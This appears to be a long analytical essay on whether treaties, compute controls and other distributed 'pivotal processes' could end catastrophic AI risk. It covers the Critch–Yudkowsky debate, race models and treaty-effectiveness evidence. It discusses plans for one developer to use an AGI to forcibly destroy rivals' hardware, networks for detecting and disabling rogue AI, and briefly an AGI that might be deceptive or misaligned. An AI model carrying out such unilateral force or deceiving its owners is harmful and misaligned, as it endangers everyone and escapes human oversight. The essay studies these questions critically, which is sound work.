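# Feasibility of distributed pivotal processes for ending AI risk, judged against events since 2023

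## The 2022 dispute over one decisive act or many combined steps

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Some researchers believe that an AGI with the wrong goals could kill everyone, and they have argued for years about how to end that danger permanently rather than just survive the first AGI. One camp held that whoever first builds a safe AGI should use it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one, by force if necessary. In April and June 2022, the mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch published two essays against that plan. He also wanted a world in which nobody can build a catastrophic AI, but he wanted many states, companies and other institutions to bring it about together. They have since had several years to start, so events now offer some evidence of whether they can.

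Critch holds a doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, Berkeley, does research at its Center for Human-Compatible AI, and co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), he also lists time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became his main opponent in this dispute. Both men thought advanced AI could end the human race, but they disagreed about what someone who believes that should plan to do.

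### Why one safe AI might not be enough

Suppose a careful company builds an aligned AGI, meaning one that does what its makers intend and harms nobody. Its rivals keep working, and as chips get cheaper and techniques spread through publications and departing staff, several more groups eventually become able to build something just as powerful. The first company's success doesn't make those groups careful. As an invented example, if ten developers each run an independent 2% risk of catastrophe per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is 87%.

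Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck. Most cards stand for harmless AI products. A few are aces, which stand for superintelligences, red for good ones and black for fatal ones. The deal continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops it. A better chess program or voice assistant does not stop the deal.

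A reader of Critch's April essay suggested that the safe AGI might protect everyone by developing vaccines against engineered viruses, deterring attackers, or helping rivals reach agreements. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubted that such defences would hold. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust a good AGI enough to let it act, and the AGI may lack resources. Byrnes thought better cybersecurity, social resilience and global coordination were all unlikely to make up for these problems, which left extreme measures such as forcibly preventing the creation of any AGI. His doubt about coordination also counts against Critch's alternative.

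### Acts, outcomes and processes

The *Acute Risk Period* entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, defines the term as the period of history when it is possible to destroy all of civilisation, by nuclear war as well as by AI. Here the term refers only to the time when some actor could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it.

MIRI (2017) put ending the acute risk period at the centre of its strategy, reasoning backwards from a good future. It argued that humanity needs a long stable stretch to work out what it wants, and can't have one while a catastrophe could come at any time, since people who make irreversible choices under that pressure will probably make terrible ones. MIRI expected that ending the period would take some new technology, most likely one that an AGI would help to develop. In its view, the AGI should have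 only the minimum abilities for the job, because every extra ability makes it harder to align, and its builders should have a long enough lead over their rivals to spend time on safety. MIRI did not think any existing project met its standards. It rated other routes to safety as less likely, though worth some of the world's effort.

A pivotal act is one large action by a single actor that is enough to end the acute risk period. Arbital originally reserved the term for actions that make a large positive difference a billion years later, but recorded that by late 2021 researchers were using it for good events that overturn the current situation and secure a win or make one far more likely. The original definition was deliberately narrow because people who want their own project to seem important can nearly always find a chain of reasoning that connects it to the fate of the world. Curing cancer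 or proving the Riemann hypothesis therefore doesn't qualify. Copying fifty researchers into software and running them at ten thousand times human speed might, since they could then do centuries of unhurried work on alignment. The forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* objects that people had begun to stretch the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades.

Arbital's list of borderline cases includes a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies. Most treaties attempt less than that, and the people who coined the term "pivotal act" weren't sure it would be enough.

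In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), Critch separated the result from the way of reaching it. A pivotal outcome is a changed state of the world that ends the acute risk period, however it comes about. A pivotal process consists of many actions by many institutions and states that together bring about such an outcome. Critch's example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of non-nuclear devices stands ready to emit electromagnetic pulses that disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. This system would result from a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and from a pivotal process if several states and companies each supplied a part, with one designing the emitters, for example, and others installing them in their own territory.

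Critch asked readers to assume that such a system would make the world safe, and conceded that it would need many more details and improvements before it could. The example therefore clarifies what the term means but isn't evidence that such a process exists.

### The harm of merely planning an act

Critch had heard the case for a pivotal act from dozens of people. At least a dozen of them, when pressed, turned out not to be joking. He laid out their reasoning in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (April 2022) roughly as follows:

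1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with extreme care.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to go on, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to build weapons that destroy the other groups' hardware, such as drones carrying small electromagnetic charges.

Critch accepted step 1. He also accepted step 2, except that he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". The rest of his case depends on this change. If the world allows dangerous projects, then the world can stop allowing them, and the first group does not have to stop them itself. That is why he rejected step 3. He expected that a company would produce other surprising capabilities well before it had an AGI. It could show them to "neutral-but-influential outsiders" who had not believed such things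 possible or worrying, and those people could then help to bring in regulation.

This shows that step 3 does not follow from the other two, but not that the outsiders will help in time. A defender of pivotal acts can accept the logical point and still expect that they won't.

Critch also argued, independently of that bet, that an organisation can do damage just by intending a pivotal act, years before it can carry one out. By force he meant methods that violate or threaten property or the norms of public communication: hacking rivals and wiping their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their chips, flooding the media with machine-generated campaigns against them, or demonstrating such powers and making threats. A company with plans like these has to hire people who can accept them. Those people will distrust neighbouring institutions, which will stop cooperating in return. As the company grows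 and staff are replaced, employees will start to suspect one another too, because a newcomer who doubts the plan looks like a possible defector. If the team ever obtains a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut the team down or defend themselves.

Critch expected the plan to cause fear and racing (cutting safety effort or time because a rival might get ahead) outside the company. Word of the plan would get out, if only through departing staff. Rival developers would then learn that someone was prepared to invade their premises and destroy their machines, perhaps hurting people by accident. They would also learn that whoever came first would decide everyone's future, including whose theory of AI safety prevailed. Both would give them a reason to hurry. In the June essay, Critch added that a chief executive has reason to worry about employing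 AGI developers who would break the law for the greater good, since one of them might sneak out with a thumb drive and turn the company's own AGI against it.

Critch presented all of this as a prediction ("is probably going to be a rough time, I predict"). He drew it from a general sense of how organisations behave and offered no example of a company that had tried. It is plausible, but he did not weigh these harms against the chance that the distributed route fails altogether.

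In the April essay, Critch agreed that humanity should develop the means to destroy hardware in an emergency, for instance when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible nation is building one unsafely. He labelled this idea A, for "Alright", and supported it partly because disabling hardware does less collateral damage than explosives would. He rejected idea B, for "Bad", which was that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build those means. He objected both to the effects of developers having that intention and to the risk in the act itself, since an AGI ordered to carry out so large an intervention might be deceptive or misaligned in ways its owners do not understand.

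### Yudkowsky's claim that no weak act exists

Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin" (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, between Critch's two essays. Critch's June essay quotes at length a passage in which Yudkowsky responds to people who hope for a gentle pivotal act, something an AI could do that is too modest to be dangerous but enough to protect the world.

Yudkowsky answered, "There are no pivotal weak acts." Keeping every other group on Earth from building an AGI takes great power, he argued, and a system that powerful cannot be safe by virtue of being weak. A weak act would be something people could already do without AI, and nobody has found one. His usual example of the power required was burning all GPUs, the graphics chips developers use to train AI. He allowed that using a language model to improve public debate would be pleasant, but said it would not stop Facebook's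 AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later, or some open-source group from doing so a year later if Facebook held back.

Critch thought the claim correct but drew the opposite lesson from it: if no single actor can do the job safely, none should try. Yudkowsky seemed to conclude that someone would have to do the unsafe thing with an AGI, although Critch admitted he wasn't sure the passage was meant as advocacy.

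The central disagreement is whether anything besides a single powerful actor could be strong enough. Dividing the work among many actors does not reduce the total work, and a worldwide network that disables computers is formidable however many governments share ownership. In comments under the June essay, Yudkowsky asked who would run such a network and what would happen to countries that refused, while MIRI's Rob Bensinger worried that extra steps and actors would slow good projects enough to make them fail.

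### What Critch hoped for and what he disclaimed

In the June essay, Critch argued that the distributed route is both safer and easier than a single decisive act. He considered it safer because it can change the world piecemeal rather than all at once. He considered it easier, even though agreement among many parties is usually harder to get, because nobody has to fear a secret plan to transform the world unilaterally and no laboratory has to recruit people who think like villains. He still considered the coordination problems very difficult, and wrote, "I'm not arguing that we (humanity) are going to succeed".

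His later estimates show that he made the argument with little optimism. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* he gave humanity less than a 10% chance of surviving the next fifty years without a major international effort to regulate AI, and about 20% overall. Together, these figures imply at least a one-in-nine chance of such an effort, and more if it would not guarantee survival. He called the probability of an adequate effort "small but worth pursuing". By October 2024, in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he put the risk of extinction at 85%. He saw a 35% chance of humanity fatally losing control of one of the first few AGI systems, and named government regulation as the main thing that might lower that figure.

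The 2023 essay also makes it harder to say what would count as a pivotal outcome. Critch put the risk from a single out-of-control AI at 15% to 25%, but the risk from the combined effects of many AI systems, each obedient to its owner, at around 50%. By those estimates, a network that detects and disables rogue AIs would not remove the larger risk.

One reason to campaign for something so unlikely is a point that Yudkowsky passed on for him in an earlier exchange, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. If people think coordination is impossible, they won't attempt it, and so it won't happen. Yudkowsky replied that some leading figures at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world. Yudkowsky was pessimistic about what happens once the technology has spread beyond them.

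Yudkowsky himself now asks for action by many states. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), he calls for an international treaty that would confine the expensive chips that train and run large AIs to a limited number of datacentres under international supervision. If diplomacy failed, the signatories would have to be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre with conventional weapons. This is a pivotal process by Critch's definitions, since many governments would have to sign and enforce the treaty, but it is not piecemeal. Yudkowsky argues that a ban has to hold everywhere, and that if the world shut down 5% of AI research, "humanity does not experience 5% fewer casualties".

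### Three claims that events can test

The pulse emitters were a placeholder. The steps that governments and companies can take in practice mostly concern compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. These steps usually target frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. To single them out, lawmakers often set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. In May 2023, Critch wanted regulators to bar Microsoft from training large models, using any threshold that would take the company out of AGI development. A government may also set up a safety institute, a public body that tests frontier models, whatever its official name. Any agreement between rivals needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping it.

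Critch's hope that such steps could end the acute risk period rests on three claims about how people and institutions behave.

*Demonstrations of capability will win outsiders over to regulation.* The April essay doesn't specify which demonstrations, which outsiders or a deadline, so anyone testing the claim fairly has to choose them. For the claim to hold, officials who had dismissed the danger would need to see what the systems can do, change their minds and pass rules that bind developers. If they became alarmed but only gave speeches, half of the claim would hold. A demonstration can also backfire if it mainly attracts investors and new competitors.

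*Developers without pivotal-act intentions will race less.* Critch reported in 2022 that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the pivotal-act philosophy. If he was right, the leading companies already met the condition he recommended, and their conduct since then is a rough test of this claim, without a control group. Racing among them would show that giving up the idea of a pivotal act is not enough to stop a race, because profit or national rivalry can also drive one. It would not prove Critch wrong, since the companies might have raced harder if they had intended pivotal acts.

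*Piecemeal steps can add up.* Everything else depends on this claim, and Critch said the least about it. He explained why gradual change is less frightening than sudden change, but not why the pieces should ever amount to a pivotal outcome. In his immune system example, each computer that becomes secure is one fewer for a rogue AI to hijack, so that part helps from the first day. But emitters installed in nineteen countries do nothing about an AI running in a twentieth. On Arbital's account, a card that slows the deal by 1% is not pivotal. A real set of treaties, laws and agencies will contain steps of both kinds. In outline, they will suffice if together they bind every capable developer, detect and stop breaches, are in place before the danger arrives, and outlast the governments that built them.

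## What theory says a distributed process must achieve

Whether partial steps can add up to a pivotal outcome depends on how little it takes to cause the catastrophe. If a single company, ministry or rich enthusiast could cause it by building a catastrophic AI, then the world is safe only if every actor able to build one holds back, from the day the first of them becomes capable until the danger has passed.

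### Five requirements from one assumption

An agreement must bind every actor capable of building the system it forbids, because any actor left out could build it lawfully (coverage). Signatories may still break the agreement, so the other parties have to notice a breach (detection), and somebody has to stop it before the system is finished, because a fine can't undo a global catastrophe (enforcement). The rules must be in force before the first actor becomes capable of building the system (speed). They must stay in force for as long as anyone could do the damage, through changes of government and through technical progress that makes the system cheaper to build or easier to hide (durability).

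Under the strict assumption, strength in one of these can't make up for weakness in another. A treaty with flawless inspections still fails if it comes into force a year late and someone has already built the AI it was meant to prevent.

An agreement may have to cover many actors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes probably had no realistic chance of success at the time, but as computing gets cheaper, more of them could succeed. An agreement also has to cover well-intentioned actors because of the "unilateralist's curse", which the same paper describes. If several responsible groups each judge whether a system is safe to build, the group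 that builds it will tend to be the one that most underestimates the danger, and its decision affects everyone.

All five requirements become easier to meet if the rest of the world can contain a rogue AI, or at least survive it.

| Requirement | If one unrestrained actor is enough | If the rest of the world can contain or survive a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every actor able to build a catastrophic AI | The actors strong enough to overwhelm everyone else's defences |
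| Detection | Every serious breach, before the system is finished | Most breaches, some of them after the system is running |
| Enforcement | Somebody physically halts the project, every time | Penalties that make breaches rarer, and repair of the damage |
| Speed | Rules in force before the first actor is capable | Rules in force before any actor is far ahead; late rules still lower the remaining risk |
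| Durability | Until nobody can build such an AI, or nobody can build it unsafely | Until defences are strong enough; a lapse means a period of higher risk |

Most existing laws are enforced to the standard in the right-hand column. Police don't catch every burglar, and societies still function. The standard in the left-hand column is closer to the one a government sets for the locks on its nuclear weapons, except that it applies to every government and company at once.

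### Whether one actor really is enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had led work on the subject at OpenAI, argued in 2022 for something like the right-hand column. In his view "no particular act needs to be pivotal", because aligned AI systems can reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how dangerous a misaligned system would be, and using up the "free energy" that such a system would need to grow explosively. This free energy is, roughly, unguarded computers and easy profits that nobody has yet claimed.

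One reader objected that a small difference in growth rates, compounded quickly, would still leave one system with decisive power over all the others. Another replied that an AI or company that refuses to trade falls behind, while one that trades also enriches its partners and can't outgrow the world economy for long. Tesla, for example, could increase its revenue by about 50% a year for ten years because it started with a tiny share of the car market, but it will have to slow down as that share grows. This argument offers some reassurance about a slow overtaking, but much less about theft or a biological attack, since neither requires a large share of the economy.

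A defender of Christiano's position added that modest changes in governance could reduce each year's risk, and that people might, with AI's help, delay dangerous AI by more than a year for every year that passes, in which case it would never arrive. No single measure would be pivotal, but people would have to sustain the whole effort, so durability would still be a strict requirement.

Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, holds that the world needs regulation even if somebody solves alignment. He argues that unless the first aligned AGI carries out a pivotal act, many other actors will eventually be able to run the same technology without its safety measures, and some could do so by mistake. He also observed that the leading laboratories ask for rules to keep almost everyone else from building AGI, which are nearly the same rules the world would need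 if alignment failed.

One critic replied that an aligned AI with a head start could build up so much industry that no later rival would catch up. Its owners could then build physical barriers against engineered germs, software without exploitable flaws, and millions of missile interceptors. In that case, the world would need a permanent ban only if technical alignment failed. Barten doubted that the public would tolerate such an expansion, and thought that a properly aligned AI would have to respect the public's refusal. He also expected attack to prove easier than defence. The disagreement over regulation therefore depends largely on whether future weapons will favour attack or defence, which nobody can settle before those weapons exist.

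Another critic objected that a regime that reliably prevented unauthorised AGI for centuries would have to be more stable than any state in history, and that its surveillance powers would work equally well against dissidents. Barten expected democracy and free expression to survive, and compared the rules to ordinary limits on what industries may do. That comparison works for a regime that checks a few large datacentres, but less well once the forbidden system fits in a basement, and technical progress tends to reduce the hardware such a system needs. Barten later returned to the rival idea in a post titled "We should think about the pivotal act again", which is listed on LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* page.

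### How quickly small failures accumulate

Under the strict assumption, an agreement can be likely to fail even when each party is reliable. In an invented example, ten actors can build a catastrophic AI, all ten have promised not to, and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping the promise in any given year. The probability that all ten keep it is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, for one year and 0.95^50, or about 0.08, for five years. The agreement will probably fail within two years.

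If monitoring detects and reverses 90% of breaches before they do harm, each actor's annual chance of an unreversed breach falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of five years without one rises to 0.78. Few other changes to the example help as much. Durability is still a problem, because the chance falls to 0.37 over twenty years. If an eleventh actor stays outside the agreement and has an even chance each year of going ahead, the five-year figure is 0.02, and better monitoring of the other ten would raise it only slightly. If all 72 programmes from the 2020 survey were capable and each had a 99% chance of complying in a given year, the chance that all of them complied for one year, without monitoring, would be just under one half.

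Christiano's view can be included in the same calculation. If only one unreversed breach in ten led to catastrophe, because the rest of the world's defences contained the others, the five-year figure for the original ten would be 0.78 without monitoring. Adding monitoring would raise it to about 0.98. Governments that can't agree on inspections could therefore get some of the same safety by strengthening their defences, provided that the defences work.

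All of these figures assume that each actor decides each year independently of the others and of its own past choices. Real actors watch one another, and an event such as a technical breakthrough may tempt all of them in the same year. If breaches cluster while each actor's average compliance stays at 95%, more years pass without any breach. In the extreme case, where all ten either comply or cheat together, the chance of a year without a breach is 0.95 instead of 0.60, and the chance of five such years in a row is 0.77. If two breaches never fall in the same year, the one-year figure is 0.50. However, inspectors who can deal with one cheat may be unable to deal with ten at once, and then the 90% figure no longer holds.

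A high average compliance rate can also hide one unreliable party. If nine parties each have a 99% chance of complying in a given year and a tenth has a 59% chance, the average is 95%, but the chance that all ten comply for five years is only about 5%.

### Objections to the distributed route

Several commenters on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* criticized Critch's proposal, and most of their objections concern one or another of the five requirements.

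Yudkowsky asked about enforcement. He wanted to know whether the plan included drones to kill political leaders who opposed it, and whether anyone could be sure that the "world dictatorship" in charge of the pulse emitters would stay friendly to its citizens. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening any adequate plan would be. A proposal can sound gentler just because its author hasn't specified who will do what to whom, and Yudkowsky saw no way to tell whether Critch's proposal was gentler until Critch specified this.

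Under the strict assumption, Yudkowsky is right that somebody has to be ready to use force. Spreading the work over many states doesn't remove that need, but it can change how they use force. Governments that have agreed in public who may inspect, who may strike and on what evidence can challenge one another's decisions, whereas a company with a secret plan answers to nobody. These checks also slow the response. A distributed process can also be specific about the violence it would use. The treaty Yudkowsky himself proposed in 2026 names the weapons its members would use against a rogue datacentre.

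Other commenters tried to design the detection half of Critch's network and found it harder than the shooting half. One of them, who had worked on secure hardware and software, sketched a cluster of machines that inspect internet traffic and send encrypted alerts to an isolated supervisor, with a person reviewing each alert before anything fires. The engineer thought it could withstand hackers fairly well, but could not see how it would recognise a rogue AI or distinguish one from an intelligence agency or a hired security tester. The engineer also wondered what the network would do if it were in the United States and the suspect AI were in China or Russia. Another commenter argued that an imprecise detector will shut down everyone's computers if it triggers easily and miss the rogue if it rarely triggers. The commenter also said that a precise detector will fall behind the technology unless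 its makers keep updating it, and that every update gives an attacker a new way in. These difficulties are a reason to monitor chips and datacentres instead of AI behaviour, since hardware is bulky and consumes a lot of power.

Rob Bensinger worried mainly about speed. He expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless some act or process prevented it, and he expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones. He was fine with slowing the whole field down, but he thought slowing the most careful project while it was building and aligning its AGI was close to suicide. He distinguished between "safer" meaning less likely to cause a bad outcome and "safer" meaning less likely to be followed by one. For example, when the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, faulty tests hurt fewer people, but the lack of testing did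 far more harm. Each extra step or participant also makes a plan harder to analyse and adds another way for it to fail.

Bensinger gave a probability of about 2 to 5% for pivotal processes "being how the future is saved, if it's saved". Because that figure assumes the future is saved, his estimate that a process will succeed would be lower still. He gave no calculation, and chose the figure to mirror one that his opponent in the thread, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, had just given for pivotal acts.

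His objection about delay applies to a rule that binds only conscientious developers, because it gives careless ones a lead, but not to a rule that binds every developer at the same moment. Extra steps make failure more likely if the plan needs all of them to work, and less likely if each is a safeguard that can stop a breach the others miss. A plan that needs five steps in a row, each with a 90% chance of working, has a 59% chance of working. If five independent safeguards each stop half of all breaches, only about 3% get past all of them. A commenter under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* wrote that a heroic team may occasionally save a nuclear reactor, but most of the safety at nuclear power plants comes from many layers of defence that keep failures from spreading.

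Both descriptions apply to an AI agreement. All five requirements must be met, but each can have backups. For example, three separate inspectorates can compensate for one another's mistakes, though adding more inspectorates won't make a missing country sign.

Another objection, from one commenter, was that Critch worried too much about what a laboratory intends. An organisation with an aligned AGI would ask it whether to act alone or with others and would take its advice, so the organisation's earlier attitude would hardly matter. Someone replied that a process might prevent anyone from building an AGI until alignment was solved, leaving no such adviser to ask. The first commenter conceded this and restated the question as whether a process can be in place before an act with an AGI becomes possible. This is the speed requirement again, and the commenter thought a "Manhattan project" on the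 technical problem was much more likely to meet the deadline.

The commenter who pressed hardest for specifics wanted people to argue about particular outcomes. The usual pivotal act has a clear outcome, in which nobody else has the hardware to build an AGI, and one can see why that world would be safe. A process's abstract advantages don't matter unless it can plausibly reach an equally clear outcome, and the commenter knew of no concrete proposal that would. Governments could in principle reach the same outcome by jointly supervising the hardware. This is only a partial answer because it doesn't explain how they would get there, so the burden of proof stays with anyone who prefers a process.

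Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems and alignment in Prague, objected to the search for one decisive thing. He thought the definition of a pivotal act excludes useful questions, such as "what class of small shifts would in aggregate move the equilibrium". His example was a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. If it works, and each year wins over a fifth of those still unconvinced, about a third of developers will remain unconvinced after five years. The process would then have failed under the strict assumption, though it would have achieved a great deal under Christiano's.

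Bensinger replied that good outcomes are like a lock that only a very specific key will open. If a pivotal act is the key, he argued, it doesn't matter how often change is gradual in general. In the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one participant complained that many vague plans sound helpful, but even many of them combined would leave the world in the acute risk period. Another allowed that a delay of a few years can be pivotal if it comes with a second plan that needs exactly that much time. For example, a six-year delay would suffice if humanity would be permanently safe once it had survived six years after the first AGI.

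That last condition is a useful test for any partial measure. If a pause or a chip control only gains time, somebody needs to say what the time is for and how much would be enough.

### A model of racing teams

Kulveit did not specify the equilibrium he had in mind, but the equilibrium of an older AI race model can be calculated. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models how careful rational teams would be if each wanted to be the first to build a very powerful AI.

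Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, while a success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more capability, rather than skipping precautions, determines who wins.

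Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now adds ε to the risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), and it drops to zero once μ is at least *en*.

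They solved two further cases. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the greatest risks. If all teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and it is only as careful as its lead over the runner-up allows. The following table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give for μ = 2, an arbitrary setting.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
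|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams generally mean more danger, and Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging projects to merge. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team rarely beats four others.

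In the model, less enmity always means less danger, which bears on Kulveit's question. With five teams that know nobody's capability, the chance of disaster is 60% at *e* = 1, 20% at *e* = 0.5 and zero at *e* = 0.4, so small improvements in relations add up to complete safety. When everyone's capability is public, the risk at *e* = 0.4 is still 39%, and some risk remains as long as there is any enmity. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now compare themselves on public benchmarks, so the case where capability is public is probably more realistic. Critch hopes that laboratories would race less if they gave up plans to destroy each other's hardware. In the model, that would lower *e*, but ordinary commercial rivalry would keep it above zero.

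The most surprising result is that teams are more dangerous when they know about capabilities than when they don't. Knowing rivals' capabilities as well as their own is usually worse than knowing only their own, though it can be better when skill (μ) and enmity (*e*) are both low. For example, with two teams and both μ and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's. The result seems to count against detection, since inspections reveal information about capabilities.

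However, the result is about knowledge of capabilities, whereas an inspector checks compliance. Teams in the model choose their safety levels without seeing anyone else's, and they have no agreement to break. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that coordination might let teams move away from the equilibrium. They also noted that secrecy interferes with trust and makes agreements harder to reach, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing tends to promote secrecy. A sensible inspectorate would report whether each party is within its limits without revealing who is ahead. That may be difficult, because the size of a datacentre is evidence of both compliance and capability.

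The model's largest simplification is that the race ends with the first AI. Only the winner's precautions count, and if its AI works, no later team can cause a disaster. In effect, the winner always carries out a successful pivotal act. Without that assumption, the losers would keep building, their carelessness would matter too, and the total risk would be higher than the formulas give. The model also leaves out governments. A reader quoted on LessWrong's *ai arms race* page suggested adding a regulator, which a test of Critch's proposal would need. Finally, the model assumes that teams know exactly how much risk each precaution removes, which no real developer knows.

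Later researchers relaxed some of these assumptions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model with a promise by developers to share extraordinary profits, which makes losing the race less bad. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the race takes many rounds, and in each round a team either follows the safety rules, which is slower and costs more, or ignores them. The chance of disaster grows with the number of rounds in which the winner ignored them. Repeated rounds can help an agreement hold, because a team can respond to what its rival did in the previous round. But in that model, only the teams that took risks lose their benefits in a disaster, so it fits an industrial accident better than a global catastrophe, which would also kill those who had been careful.

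*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support to the idea that weak competitors take the greatest risks. If that holds outside the laboratory, the designers of an agreement should worry most about the parties who are losing, and a rule that freezes the current ranking gives those parties a reason to cheat.

Not everyone accepts that states and companies are in this kind of trap. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, rejects the usual argument that racing is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They argue that racing isn't in a country's own interest, because it raises the risk of catastrophe and makes the opponent more likely to race as well, and because its advocates may overestimate the prize. If they are right, enforcement becomes much easier,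 since parties who would rather not race need reassurance that the others have stopped, which inspections can provide without many punishments. But every important party has to see its interests this way, and under the strict assumption a single party that doesn't is enough to make the process fail.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a more recent model that does include a regulator. It takes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three leading companies develop AI at full speed for 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the regulated version, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which lowers the chance to about 40%. In a milder version, the chance falls from 25% to 10%. These numbers are illustrative assumptions, not evidence of what regulation would achieve. A more informative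 finding is that removing the contest between the companies, before changing anything else, closes most of the gap between racing and coordination in every case the paper reports. That favours measures that reduce the reward for coming first. But even with working assessors and a government willing to use them, a 40% chance of catastrophe would be far from a pivotal outcome.

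## What earlier treaties on dangerous technologies achieved

A distributed process would probably need at least one treaty. Governments have signed more than 250,000, and the record of how often those treaties did what their signatories wanted gives a rough idea of the process's chances.

### How often treaties work

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first attempt to measure the effects of treaties across many fields, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the project took ten years. His team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Only 82 reported their results in enough detail for the team to combine them.

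The studies measured very different things, from trade flows to child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman converted every result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its statistical uncertainty. A high value means that chance is unlikely to explain the change, but the change may still be small.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their signatories intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no significant effect on average. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no measurable difference. Poirier added in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade treaties worked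 with or without enforcement.

An AI agreement would be a security treaty, so this base rate is discouraging. It is even more discouraging if a single breach could be fatal, because the studies measured whether a treaty changed behaviour on average, not whether it prevented every violation. The finding on transparency also counts against any plan that relies on developers and governments publishing what they do.

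There are reasons to discount the result, though. Poirier and Hoffman concede that researchers may have studied many of these treaties too little to find an effect. They also left out treaties between two countries, a category that includes the main Soviet-American arms agreements and would include a deal between the United States and China. Smaller negotiating groups did better, and Poirier says those with fewer than about five countries did especially well. Few countries can train a frontier model, so a small group could include most of the actors that matter at first.

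The finding on enforcement deserves some trust because the study's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, planned the comparison by enforcement mechanism in advance. But governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they intend to keep anyway. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that this kind of selection is a real problem in estimating what treaties do, but maintains that a treaty can both attract willing states and restrain them.

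### The Montreal Protocol

Environmental treaties did badly as a group, but the Montreal Protocol is the standard example of success. In 1974 the chemists Frank Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the protocol in September 1987. Rich countries froze their CFC production in 1989 and had to end it by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the protocol, and according to *Lessons for COP30* it has eliminated 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

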